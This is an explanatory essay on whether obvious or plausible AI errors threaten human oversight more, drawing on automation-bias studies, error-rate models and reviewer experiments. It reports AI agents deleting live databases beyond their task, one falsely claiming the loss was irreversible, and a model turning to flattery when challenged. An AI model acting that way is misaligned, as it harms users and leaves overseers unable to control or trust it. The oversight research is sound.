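# Are obvious AI errors safer than plausible ones for human oversight?

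## What makes an AI error obvious or plausible

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. Lawyers check AI-drafted briefs, doctors check suggested diagnoses, and AI companies pay raters to judge chatbot answers. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) found that the New York court system's rules and guidance on AI treat careful human review as sufficient protection. Whether it is sufficient depends on how often the system fails, how much harm the failures cause, and how likely someone is to catch them first. Williams found that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often it fails.

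Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, gives the example of an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable and gets one of two wrong answers. One discusses a parking fine and relies on a court decision dated 2087, so the worker can reject it just by reading it. The other addresses the right clause, reads like a solicitor's letter, and cites a real decision from the right court and year, but reports the opposite of what the court held. To catch that error, the worker needs a reason to check the answer, and then has to find the decision, read it, and know enough law to see that the summary has it backwards.

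The worker is a *reviewer*, meaning anyone who checks an AI output before it is used, whether a user, a professional, a paid rater or an overseer. The parking-fine answer contains an *obvious error*, which the particular reviewer could recognise unaided and with little effort. The misreported decision is a *plausible error*, which resembles a correct output and so takes outside checking, long effort or special knowledge to recognise. *Detectability* is the probability that a given reviewer, under given conditions, recognises an error.

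That probability depends partly on the output. Williams observes that a misspelled word, a fabricated citation, a missing authority and a misread argument have "very different detection profiles". The misspelling is visible on the page. A fabricated citation can look perfect, but a search of a legal database exposes it. A missing authority (a binding decision that the draft should have cited) leaves nothing on the page to search for, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work. Plausible errors therefore vary greatly in how much work they take to find.

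Whether an error is obvious also depends on the reviewer. A specialist who knew the misreported decision would spot the mistake at once. Stein argues that people who don't know what a sound answer looks like fall back on fluency and structure as signs of quality. But knowledge doesn't fully protect reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which experience made radiologists less influenced by wrong suggestions but did not eliminate the effect.

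Then there is time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If a draft contains a defect that takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ).

When κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of such defects in five minutes of checking and 86% in ten. In this model, κ is a fair numerical proxy for obviousness. It might be a few seconds for the parking fine and several hours for the missing authority.

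Reviewers consider the effort of checking when they choose V. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort. Interfaces can make checking easier or harder. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that people defer to AI most in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and when the software encourages them to accept its output by default.

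### Being able to see an error and noticing it

An obvious error is one that the reviewer could recognise, even if they miss it. Detectability concerns whether they actually recognise it. A worker who skims may forward even the parking-fine answer. Williams recounts *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents with fabricated material despite their firm's written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

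Much of the gap comes from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Mosier and colleagues define it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*).

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on simulated flight tasks, distinguishes two kinds of mistake people make when using automated aids. A *commission error* is following a wrong automated directive without verifying it, or despite contrary information. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. In prescribing, a doctor makes a commission error by changing a sound prescription because of a false alert, and an omission error by overlooking a dangerous dose because no alert appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of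 error in one experiment.

In Skitka's study, people with an automated aid missed events that people without one caught, even though accurate gauges stayed on the screen throughout. Such lapses have more to do with attention than with knowledge. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency sets in when several tasks compete for an operator's attention.

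Williams uses "commission" and "omission" for errors in the AI's draft, where a commission is a false statement and an omission is a missing authority. Research on automation bias uses the same words for the person's mistakes. An omission in the draft can lead to one by the person, since a lawyer who trusts a draft with a missing authority will probably miss it too.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, so someone may distrust a system and still rely on it because a deadline leaves no choice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as typically unintentional.

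*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition. Over-reliance occurs only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. The opposite error is to start with the wrong answer, receive right advice and refuse to switch. By this definition, a doctor who would have made the AI's mistake unprompted has not over-relied. The stricter definition suits experiments in which people answer first and then see the advice. A reviewer who starts from a finished draft usually has no first answer to switch from, so the broader definition is more usable for review. Its natural measure is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers judge correct.

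### Sensitivity and strictness

A reviewer could bring the false acceptance rate to zero by rejecting everything, but the review would then be useless. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell correct outputs from errors and how readily they reject outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to the oversight of AI.

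We can model review by assuming that every output gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong, whether weak or strong. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look odd. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the strength of impression at which the reviewer rejects an output. Plausible errors are wrong outputs that seem no more wrong than many correct ones, so a reviewer who lowers the threshold enough to catch them will also reject many correct outputs.

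*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives figures for two people taking a face-memory test, and they apply directly to reviewing. A moderate reviewer rejects 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of correct ones, while a strict reviewer rejects 98% and 50%. Both have the same sensitivity, two standard deviations, and differ only in their threshold for rejecting an output. On 1,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong, the strict reviewer catches 14 more errors but also rejects 306 more correct outputs.

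Whether that trade is worth making depends on the stakes and on how common errors are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule that the best threshold for rejecting an output rises with the ratio of correct outputs to wrong ones and falls as missed errors become more harmful. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same extra strictness catches about three more errors but rejects 333 more good outputs. Someone reviewing a very accurate system therefore has good reason to let more through. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds, in a model of advice-taking, that a general readiness to accept advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person but can harm them when the person is more accurate.

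A test of reviewers also has to include correct outputs. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

To measure sensitivity separately from strictness, researchers plot the share of wrong outputs rejected against the share of correct outputs rejected at every possible threshold. The area under this receiver operating characteristic curve, the *AUROC*, measures how well a signal separates wrong outputs from correct ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output arouses more suspicion than a randomly chosen correct one. Wixted's two people lie on the same curve, with an AUROC of about 0.92. The measure applies equally well to machine signals, such as the confidence score a model attaches to its answer.

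### The undetected error rate

What matters to whoever depends on the review is how many wrong outputs get past it. Let e be the system's error rate and d the detectability of its errors, averaged over the errors it makes. If reviewers reject every error they recognise, the *undetected error rate*, the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass review, is

u = e(1 − d).

Lijo uses the same product under the name of the escaped-defect rate.

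Suppose System A errs on 10% of its outputs and reviewers catch 90% of its errors. Then u is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1.0%. System B errs on 2% of its outputs and reviewers catch 20% of its errors, which gives 0.02 × 0.80, or 1.6%. The more accurate system lets more errors through. B makes a fifth as many errors as A, but each one is eight times as likely to pass, so B would need an error rate below 1.25% to do better than A. (Per thousand outputs, A's reviewers also have 90 caught errors to deal with and B's have four, a cost that u leaves out.)

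The numbers are invented, but 20% is not an unrealistic value for d. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted.

Lijo's search formula gives a rough idea of how different the errors of A and B would have to be. If reviewers spend five minutes on each output, they catch 90% of errors that take 2.2 minutes to find on average, and 20% of errors that take 22 minutes. To bring B level with A, reviewers would have to catch half of B's errors, which would take about fifteen and a half minutes per output, whether or not the output contains an error.

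If errors are equally difficult, sensible relaxation by reviewers when a system is usually right does not seem to be enough to cause the reversal. Suppose that, for the moderate reviewer, missing an error is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct output. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer's best policy is to catch 84% of errors. At 2%, the best policy is to relax until the catch rate is about 56%, and u still falls, from 1.6% to 0.9%.

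Lijo's own model predicts less benefit from accuracy. A reviewer who knows the true error rate and minimises total time, including time later lost to escaped defects, checks less as the system improves, and the reduction in checking exactly cancels the improvement. With κ at 5 minutes, 10 minutes to repair a defect and 600 minutes lost to each one that escapes, u stays at about 0.85% whether the system errs on 2% of outputs or 30%. It falls only when the error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point checking no longer saves time. As long as checking does save time, u is proportional to κ, so errors that take twice as long to find get through twice as often. The exact cancellation depends on the shape of the search curve, and Lijo reports that u drifts under other shapes.

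A reversal as large as the one between A and B therefore also requires errors that are harder to find, or reviewers who overestimate the system. Lijo tested the effect of overestimation using an AI reviewer that checked drafts against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Human reviewers may well respond less sharply, since the model tended to check either everything or nothing.

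## Three views of which errors endanger oversight

Some people who write about human review think plausible errors endanger it, because reviewers let them through. Others reply that reviewers miss obvious errors too, and that an obvious error can do damage even when someone spots it. A third group would rank errors by frequency and harm instead of visibility. They disagree partly about what numbers to put into the undetected error rate, e(1 − d), and partly about whether that rate measures the right thing.

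### Plausible errors are the greater danger

Language models that write code sometimes call functions or whole libraries that don't exist. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the software developer Willison (2025) considers these mistakes the least harmful kind because the program fails with an error message as soon as anyone runs it. The developer can then fix the code or paste the message back into the model. Willison worries more about code that runs but does the wrong thing. It usually has good variable names, convincing comments and a logical structure, so it looks like the work of a careful programmer. Prose can't be tested by running it, so a reader needs fact-checking skills to find even an invented fact.

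In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* applied the same reasoning to everyday use. According to the article, obvious hallucinations (statements a model makes up) are easy to catch, and the real trouble comes from false answers that sound convincing. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, told Axios that language models are "plausibility engines", not "truth engines", because their makers optimise them for qualities such as speed and user satisfaction.

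Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Reviewers can't check everything, so they check mainly when something seems wrong.
2. A plausible error gives them no such cue, and they use the output.
3. Later work builds on the error.
4. Because nobody has identified the error, nobody trusts the system less or corrects it, and the next error of the same sort passes just as easily.

Stein focuses on the second step and adds that reviewers can get worse at noticing errors. In one of Stein's examples, a hiring manager relies on AI summaries of job applications, reads fewer applications, and gradually loses a sense of what a strong candidate looks like. Without that sense, the manager is less likely to notice an invented detail in a summary.

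*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, shows how a plausible error can replace an obvious one. A developer whose copy of the firm's tool Vendetect kept crashing asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function and submitted a fix. The reviewer, who had written that function months earlier, found the explanation plausible. The fix stopped the crash, but the tool's output was now empty. Users notice a crash, but they can mistake empty output for a sign that the tool found nothing. The reviewer caught the problem by running the program and its tests, so the case supports Willison's advice as much as the worry behind it.

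People may fail to catch a plausible error even when they suspect one. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model's replies used persuasion techniques such as flattery.

Because errors spread, which is the third step, small differences in the undetected error rate become larger ones. Undetected errors make up 1.0% of outputs from System A, which errs often but visibly, and 1.6% of outputs from System B, which errs rarely but plausibly. If a piece of work draws on 20 outputs and the errors are independent, it contains at least one undetected error 18% of the time with A and 28% of the time with B. Axios gives two examples of errors that reached print. The *New York Times* found made-up or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI, and an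 AI reporter lost his job after publishing quotations that a model had invented.

The fourth step may matter most. Reviewers who judge a system by the errors they catch would estimate A's error rate at 9%, close to the true 10%, and B's at 0.4%, a fifth of the true 2%.

Such underestimates can lead to larger ones. Suppose that a reviewer in Lijo's search model starts with the true error rate, decides how much to check, and then revises the estimate to match the errors caught. The effort of finding and repairing an error and the harm from missing one are the same as before. When the system errs on 10% of outputs, the reviewer's estimate settles at about 9% and they keep catching nine errors in ten. When it errs on 2%, they catch 58% of the errors at first and conclude that the error rate is 1.2%. They then check less, catch 26%, and conclude that it is 0.5%. At that rate checking no longer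 seems worth the time, so they stop. Errors then get through in 2% of outputs, compared with 0.9% for the less accurate system.

With these figures, reviewers stop checking whenever the true error rate is below about 3.4%. If errors take twice as long to find, that threshold rises to 6.8%. Errors that are harder to find therefore make reviewers more likely to stop checking a system that still needs it. The calculation assumes that missed errors are never discovered later. A reviewer who traced a later loss back to the AI would raise their estimate of the error rate again.

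Researchers in AI safety have a similar worry about training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers what would happen if AI agents took over alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. If people judge this research in systematically flawed ways, agents trained on their judgements will learn the flaws. Where the work is hard to judge, the errors that remain will resemble the ones people miss. Some arguments may also be impossible for people to follow. The paper says that many errors of this kind are "currently relatively easy to catch", but that this will probably change as agents take on tasks that are harder to verify.

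If all this is right, developers should prefer systems that fail in ways people can see, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Zhou and colleagues made a related argument in *Nature* in 2024, calling for AI with a predictable distribution of errors in high-stakes work. *Avoidance*, where a model declines or fails to answer, would then be the safest failure, because nobody can mistake it for an answer. If System B declined in eight of the 20 cases per thousand where it would have been wrong, its undetected error rate would fall from 1.6% to just under 1.0%, slightly lower than A's. It would probably also decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

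### Obvious errors are not safe

The comparison between A and B assumed that reviewers catch 90% of A's obvious errors. If they caught fewer than 84%, more errors would get past them with A than with B. People who doubt that obvious errors are safe start from this difference between what reviewers could catch and what they do catch.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge of teaching videos after researchers planted errors among its judgements. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements. They caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives. The AUROC was 0.77, meaning that experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct judgement about three times in four. Judging a lesson takes skill and attention, and some of the missed errors were probably plausible, so the 44% does not cleanly measure how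 often people catch obvious errors.

The experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, and *EduPanel* concludes that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. An expert who rejects a wrong AI judgement has no reason to change their own sound rating, so leaving it alone isn't necessarily a failure. But in a workplace where the AI's draft goes out unless someone stops it, recognising an error and doing nothing would let the error through.

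Obvious errors also take up time, since A's reviewers have far more caught errors to repair than B's. If each repair takes 10 minutes and each escaped error takes up 600, A's errors use 6,900 minutes per thousand outputs and B's use 9,640, so A is still the better system. But if each escaped error took up less than about 143 minutes, B would be better despite letting more errors through. That seems realistic for routine emails and meeting notes.

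These totals leave out the time spent looking for errors, which can use up the hours the tool saved, according to Axios. Reviewers under pressure may then stop looking. Axios cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers didn't check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts a similar problem in research, where agents could produce so much work that reviewers have to rush.

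Obvious errors also affect trust. Someone who gives up on a useful system after a ridiculous mistake loses its correct answers too. Psychologists study this tendency to give up as algorithm aversion. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people rated a system as less accurate when it failed on easy tasks than when it failed on hard ones. Willison complains about developers who lose all confidence in language models after encountering one invented function.

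In *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, Krycho agrees with those developers that obvious errors are the least dangerous, but argues that a tool which gets the most basic, checkable things wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too. On that reasoning, an obvious error is a useful warning of subtler ones.

Willison and Krycho both want developers to test everything, so they disagree less than their tone suggests. They differ on how much people can infer from an obvious error about the errors nobody has noticed. Losing confidence after an obvious error is reasonable if systems that make more obvious errors also make more subtle ones. But if developers of AI systems remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, users still face much of the danger without that warning.

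#### When the reviewer sees the error too late

An AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text, can do irreversible damage before anyone can review its actions. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task and decided by itself to fix a problem by deleting the database, without asking for confirmation.

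Abdelwahab explains how this was possible in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account, and used it to send Railway a command to delete the storage. Customers had 48 hours to cancel a deletion made through Railway's website, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the storage immediately, and the backups disappeared from view as well.

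*AI agents behaving badly*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. The deletion took nine seconds. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the data. Railway later restored the database, apparently in full, and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

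Nobody could have mistaken the missing database for a successful repair, so d was close to 1 for this error. The deletion still happened because the agent acted before anyone could review its decision. Catching an error prevents harm only if there is still time to stop or reverse it. Abdelwahab therefore proposes making destructive actions slow and easy to undo, which helps with any destructive mistake that someone notices within the 48 hours.

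Even so, the error's visibility probably helped PocketOS. Crane knew immediately that something had gone wrong and raised the alarm. If the agent had quietly altered a few rental records each day, the company might not have noticed until its backups contained the altered records too. The case shows that an obvious error can be very dangerous, but not that a plausible error in the same database would have been safer.

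In an earlier incident, an obvious error came with a plausible one. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. The user, Jason Lemkin, saw what had happened. But according to *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (The Stack, 2025), he seemed to believe the agent's statement that the deletion was irreversible, although Replit's documentation described a way to roll back database changes. Because of the false statement, he might never have recovered the data.

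### Visibility is the wrong thing to rank errors by

Another view starts from the fact that the same error can be obvious to one person and invisible to another. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes error itself as a "relational event" that arises between an output and its reader.

Three researchers evaluated answers from four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat). Two analysts judged the same answers and then studied the evaluations. The first of three rounds used questions about real events, the second used everyday problems, and the third used six questions meant to mislead the chatbots, for instance by asking about things that didn't exist.

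The evaluators often reacted differently to the same flaw. When DeepSeek planned a train journey without giving a timetable, two evaluators noted the omission, but one gave the answer the lowest score for relevance and the other gave it a middling score. The third gave it the highest score and made no comment. Evaluators also tended to reward long answers with many references, regardless of the references' quality.

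Evaluators passed over some flaws that they could have found from the response alone. Le Chat was asked to plan a trip to Japan for someone who wanted to see cherry blossom and could travel only in mid-May. It recommended three cherry blossom festivals held at other times, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by mid-May. Evaluators rarely reported misplaced material of this kind.

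One of the study's examples is harder to interpret. Gemini was asked about changes made by a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. It correctly said so, then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The analysts regarded the list as misleading speculation, but none of the three evaluators reported it. The evaluators may have missed the problem, or they may have thought that an honest correction followed by related information was a good answer. In the second case, they and the analysts disagreed about what counts as an error.

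Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their group was small and came from one institution, and that the workload overwhelmed evaluators and analysts. They also changed the questions and the scoring method between rounds, so a difference between rounds could come from either. The study illustrates how readers contribute to missed errors, but it can't establish how often they miss them.

Their claim that error is relational also needs narrowing. Who is reading affects whether the reader notices that a UNESCO charter is fictional and, to some extent, whether an unhelpful answer counts as wrong, but not whether UNESCO adopted the charter. This is a good reason not to label an output "obvious" or "plausible" once and for all. Researchers can still measure detectability for a stated group of reviewers under stated conditions, just as a doctor can measure how often a group of patients responds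 to a drug even though individuals respond differently.

A more practical argument is that visibility matters less than harm. If h is the average harm done by an undetected error, the expected harm per output is

e(1 − d)h.

The factor 1 − d cannot exceed 1, and it falls below 0.1 only when reviewers catch more than nine errors in ten. If reviewers seldom do that well, making an error harder to see can multiply the expected harm by about ten at most. The harm from an uncaught error varies far more, from a clumsy sentence to a deleted database. B's errors are much harder to see than A's and get through 1.6 times as often, but B is still the safer system if each of its errors does less than about 63% as much harm as one of A's.

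Supporters of this view can also point out that reducing e helps no matter who the reviewer is. A high d may depend on one careful expert with plenty of time, and it can fall when that person is away.

But frequency and harm are hard to measure without detecting errors. If the people who grade a system's outputs miss the same errors as its users, the measured error rate will be too low, and it will be furthest below the true rate where errors are most plausible. Graders who caught one in five of B's errors would report a rate of 0.4% and leave the harm done by the other four out of their records. Anyone who wants to rank errors by frequency and harm therefore needs reference answers, automatic tests or much more careful graders, at least until they know how many errors ordinary graders miss. Engineers who rate the risks of machinery have long scored how hard a failure is to detect, along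 with its severity and frequency, though how best to combine the scores is a separate problem.

### Mistakes that differ in kind from human ones

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that "weirdness", rather than frequency or severity, distinguishes AI mistakes from human ones. Their argument doesn't fit neatly into any of these positions.

People design checks around the ways people fail. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same job for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Such checks work because human errors follow patterns. They tend to occur at the edge of a person's knowledge, come in clusters, and increase with tiredness. People who are bad at calculus also tend to say so when asked a calculus question.

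Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' mistakes follow none of these patterns. The mistakes are spread more evenly across subjects, so a model that handles a business problem well may still make a basic error about what money is. Its absurd claims are also worded as confidently as its true ones. Checks that rely on errors clustering by subject, increasing with tiredness or coming with admitted ignorance will therefore work badly on models.

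Where errors fall matters even when each one is obvious. Suppose a reviewer has time to check two of a document's ten parts. If 80% of a human author's errors are in the two hardest parts, the reviewer can catch up to 80% of them by checking those two. If a model's errors are spread evenly across all ten, the reviewer can catch at most 20%, however easy they are to recognise. Finding one error also gives the reviewer less information about where the others are.

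Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, describes an error that fits this pattern. While moving a section of code from one file to another, a language model changed "break" to "continue". This turned an error-logging routine into an infinite loop and crashed the system. People normally move code by cutting and pasting, which leaves it unchanged, so a reviewer has little reason to reread a moved section word by word. Yet anyone comparing the two versions side by side would have seen the change.

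The argument most strongly supports people who doubt that obvious errors are safe, because it explains how reviewers who know enough can still miss something easy to see. It also supports the claim that visibility depends on the setting, since the changed word is hard to notice when skimming a long reorganisation but trivial to find with a program that compares moved text with the original. It partly supports and partly weakens the case of those who worry most about plausible errors. Weird content, such as advice to eat rocks, makes an error easier to recognise, but people are less likely to look for errors in a weird location.

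Schneier and Sanders were writing in January 2025 about the models of the time, and they give examples rather than measurements. Researchers can test whether errors fall evenly across subjects, and the answer may differ between models. Schneier and Sanders themselves note some human-like tendencies, such as responding to small changes in a question's wording, as people do in opinion polls, and guessing familiar answers.

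They propose two remedies. One is to use new kinds of checks, such as asking a model the same question many times in different words and combining the answers. People would find this repetition annoying. The other is to train models to make more human-like mistakes, for example by penalising unintelligible mistakes more heavily. In a commentary on their essay, United Nations University says that human-like mistakes would be easier to catch with existing safeguards.

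That second remedy could backfire, because human-like mistakes would be easier to predict and look for but might also be easier to believe. Schneier and Sanders suggest using methods similar to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that when work is hard to judge, training on human feedback leaves behind the errors that people don't notice. Training against weirdness could therefore remove the obvious errors that alert reviewers to a problem. It would help reviewers only if the remaining errors became predictable enough to make up for looking more convincing.

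### The factual questions that divide the views

Much of this dispute depends on facts, including how many obvious errors reviewers catch with ordinary time and motivation. In the example of A and B, the visibly flawed system, A, is safer if reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors but more dangerous if they catch 80%. The dispute also depends on whether experts catch plausible errors. If they caught more than half of B's errors, B would again be safer, and the sensible policy would be to use B, the more accurate system, with expert review.

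It also matters which errors models stop making as they improve. A system that makes fewer errors of every kind is an improvement on almost any view. If its obvious errors disappear faster than its plausible ones, the share of errors caught in review, d, falls along with the error rate, e. The undetected error rate may then fall much less than e, and it rises if the chance of an error passing review, 1 − d, grows by a larger factor than e shrinks.

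The effect of visible errors on trust could support either side. If people check later outputs more carefully after seeing an obvious error, some obvious errors are worth having. If they abandon the system, or go back to trusting it after a few good answers, the errors do harm and provide little protection.

Finally, the answer depends on whether anyone can raise detectability and measure it reliably. If an assistant or a better interface can expose plausible errors with little effort, those errors become less dangerous even if the model doesn't improve. But if detectability varies so much between reviewers and settings that a measurement from one workplace is a poor guide to the next, ranking errors by it won't help much, even if plausible errors do the most damage.

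## Do reviewers catch errors they are able to see?

When a reviewer misses an error, it is usually hard to tell whether they lacked the knowledge to spot it or didn't use the knowledge they had. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed most of that uncertainty in an experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The mark supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and it was always wrong. Some exercises had four correct answers and deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others had one correct answer and deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The experiment randomly assigned each teacher an exercise and a supposed source for the mark.

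To find the error, teachers only had to count the correct answers and double the result. They then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved, and the researchers measured how far that mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted effect of AI label (95% interval) |
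|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Even when teachers believed that a colleague had made the mistake, their marks were on average nearly half as far from the fair mark as the harsh suggestion was. The AI label widened this gap by 0.20 points in the raw averages, or by 0.30 points after the researchers adjusted for differences in teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties. The paper's headline figure of a 22% increase uses the adjusted effect, while the raw averages give a 14% increase.

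For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference. The interval is wide enough to include an effect in either direction as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

The experiment's main outcome was the size of the remaining gap, not the share of teachers who corrected the mark, although Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a press article about the study, says that for harsh marks the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction". As a rough guide, if every teacher had either fixed the mark completely or left it at 5, 46% would have left the harsh mark alone under a colleague's name and 53% under the AI's. For the lenient mark, the shares would have been 64% under a colleague's name and 60% under the AI's. Many teachers presumably made partial corrections, so these aren't real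 catch rates, but they show that little of the problem came from the AI label. Similarly, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that physicians' accuracy suffered about equally when the same wrong advice came from a supposed AI system or a supposed human expert.

Missed errors may not explain all of the remaining gap. Teachers tended to raise marks in both versions, which brought them closer to a fair mark of 8 and further from a fair mark of 2. Several wrote that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account when grading. A teacher might have seen that only one answer was correct, recognised the error, and still given a 4 as encouragement. The comparison between labels avoids this problem, because generous teachers were equally likely to get either label.

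Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. They attribute 73% of the label's effect to how able teachers thought the grader was, and 47% to how responsible they thought it was. (The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.) This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so those who had left a mark alone had a reason to rate the grader well. The effect of the label on harsh marks is much better established than the reason for it.

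The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but it was undetectable among other teachers. Monash Business School concludes that the most capable users of AI may be the most deferential. The paper's conclusion is more cautious because the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap.

The teachers also had little reason to be careful. The researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey, the median teacher spent about seven minutes on all 21 questions, and no student's grade depended on the answers. Teachers might take more care over a real student's mark, or less if they had forty more to grade that evening. But the experiment shows that showing a qualified reviewer the correct answer isn't enough to make them use it.

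### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

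When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at all experience levels chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, these groups averaged five months, 13 months and nearly 11 years of experience with mammograms. The most experienced group included only five radiologists.

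The fall from 80% to 20% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any gain from correct ones. The two effects can't be separated because, as the researchers acknowledged, they had no comparison with radiologists reading alone. If inexperienced readers would have scored 60% unaided, for example, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

It is also uncertain whether the less experienced readers could have seen the errors. Inexperienced readers gave their own skill a median score of two out of ten and the system's accuracy nine out of ten. Someone who believes that should usually follow the system. The very experienced readers are better evidence that people fail to use what they know, because they had years of practice and still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong.

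*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the system was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate doesn't by itself explain why readers followed a given wrong suggestion. If anything, it gave them more chances to discover that the system was unreliable. But it does affect their overall accuracy. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced readers' figures imply an overall accuracy of 62%. If they reacted the same way to a system that was wrong 5% of the time, their accuracy would be 77%. They might not, because people may check less after a long run of good performance.

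The simulation makes it hard to say how visible a real system's errors would be, because researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong and by how much. A real system might make most of its mistakes on images that radiologists also find difficult, or it might fail on easy ones where a radiologist would notice immediately.

#### The same readers with and without AI

Other experiments also measured how reviewers performed without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. Their misses with the AI were omission errors, and they could evidently have seen many of those cancers without it. The study was small, and its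 designers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

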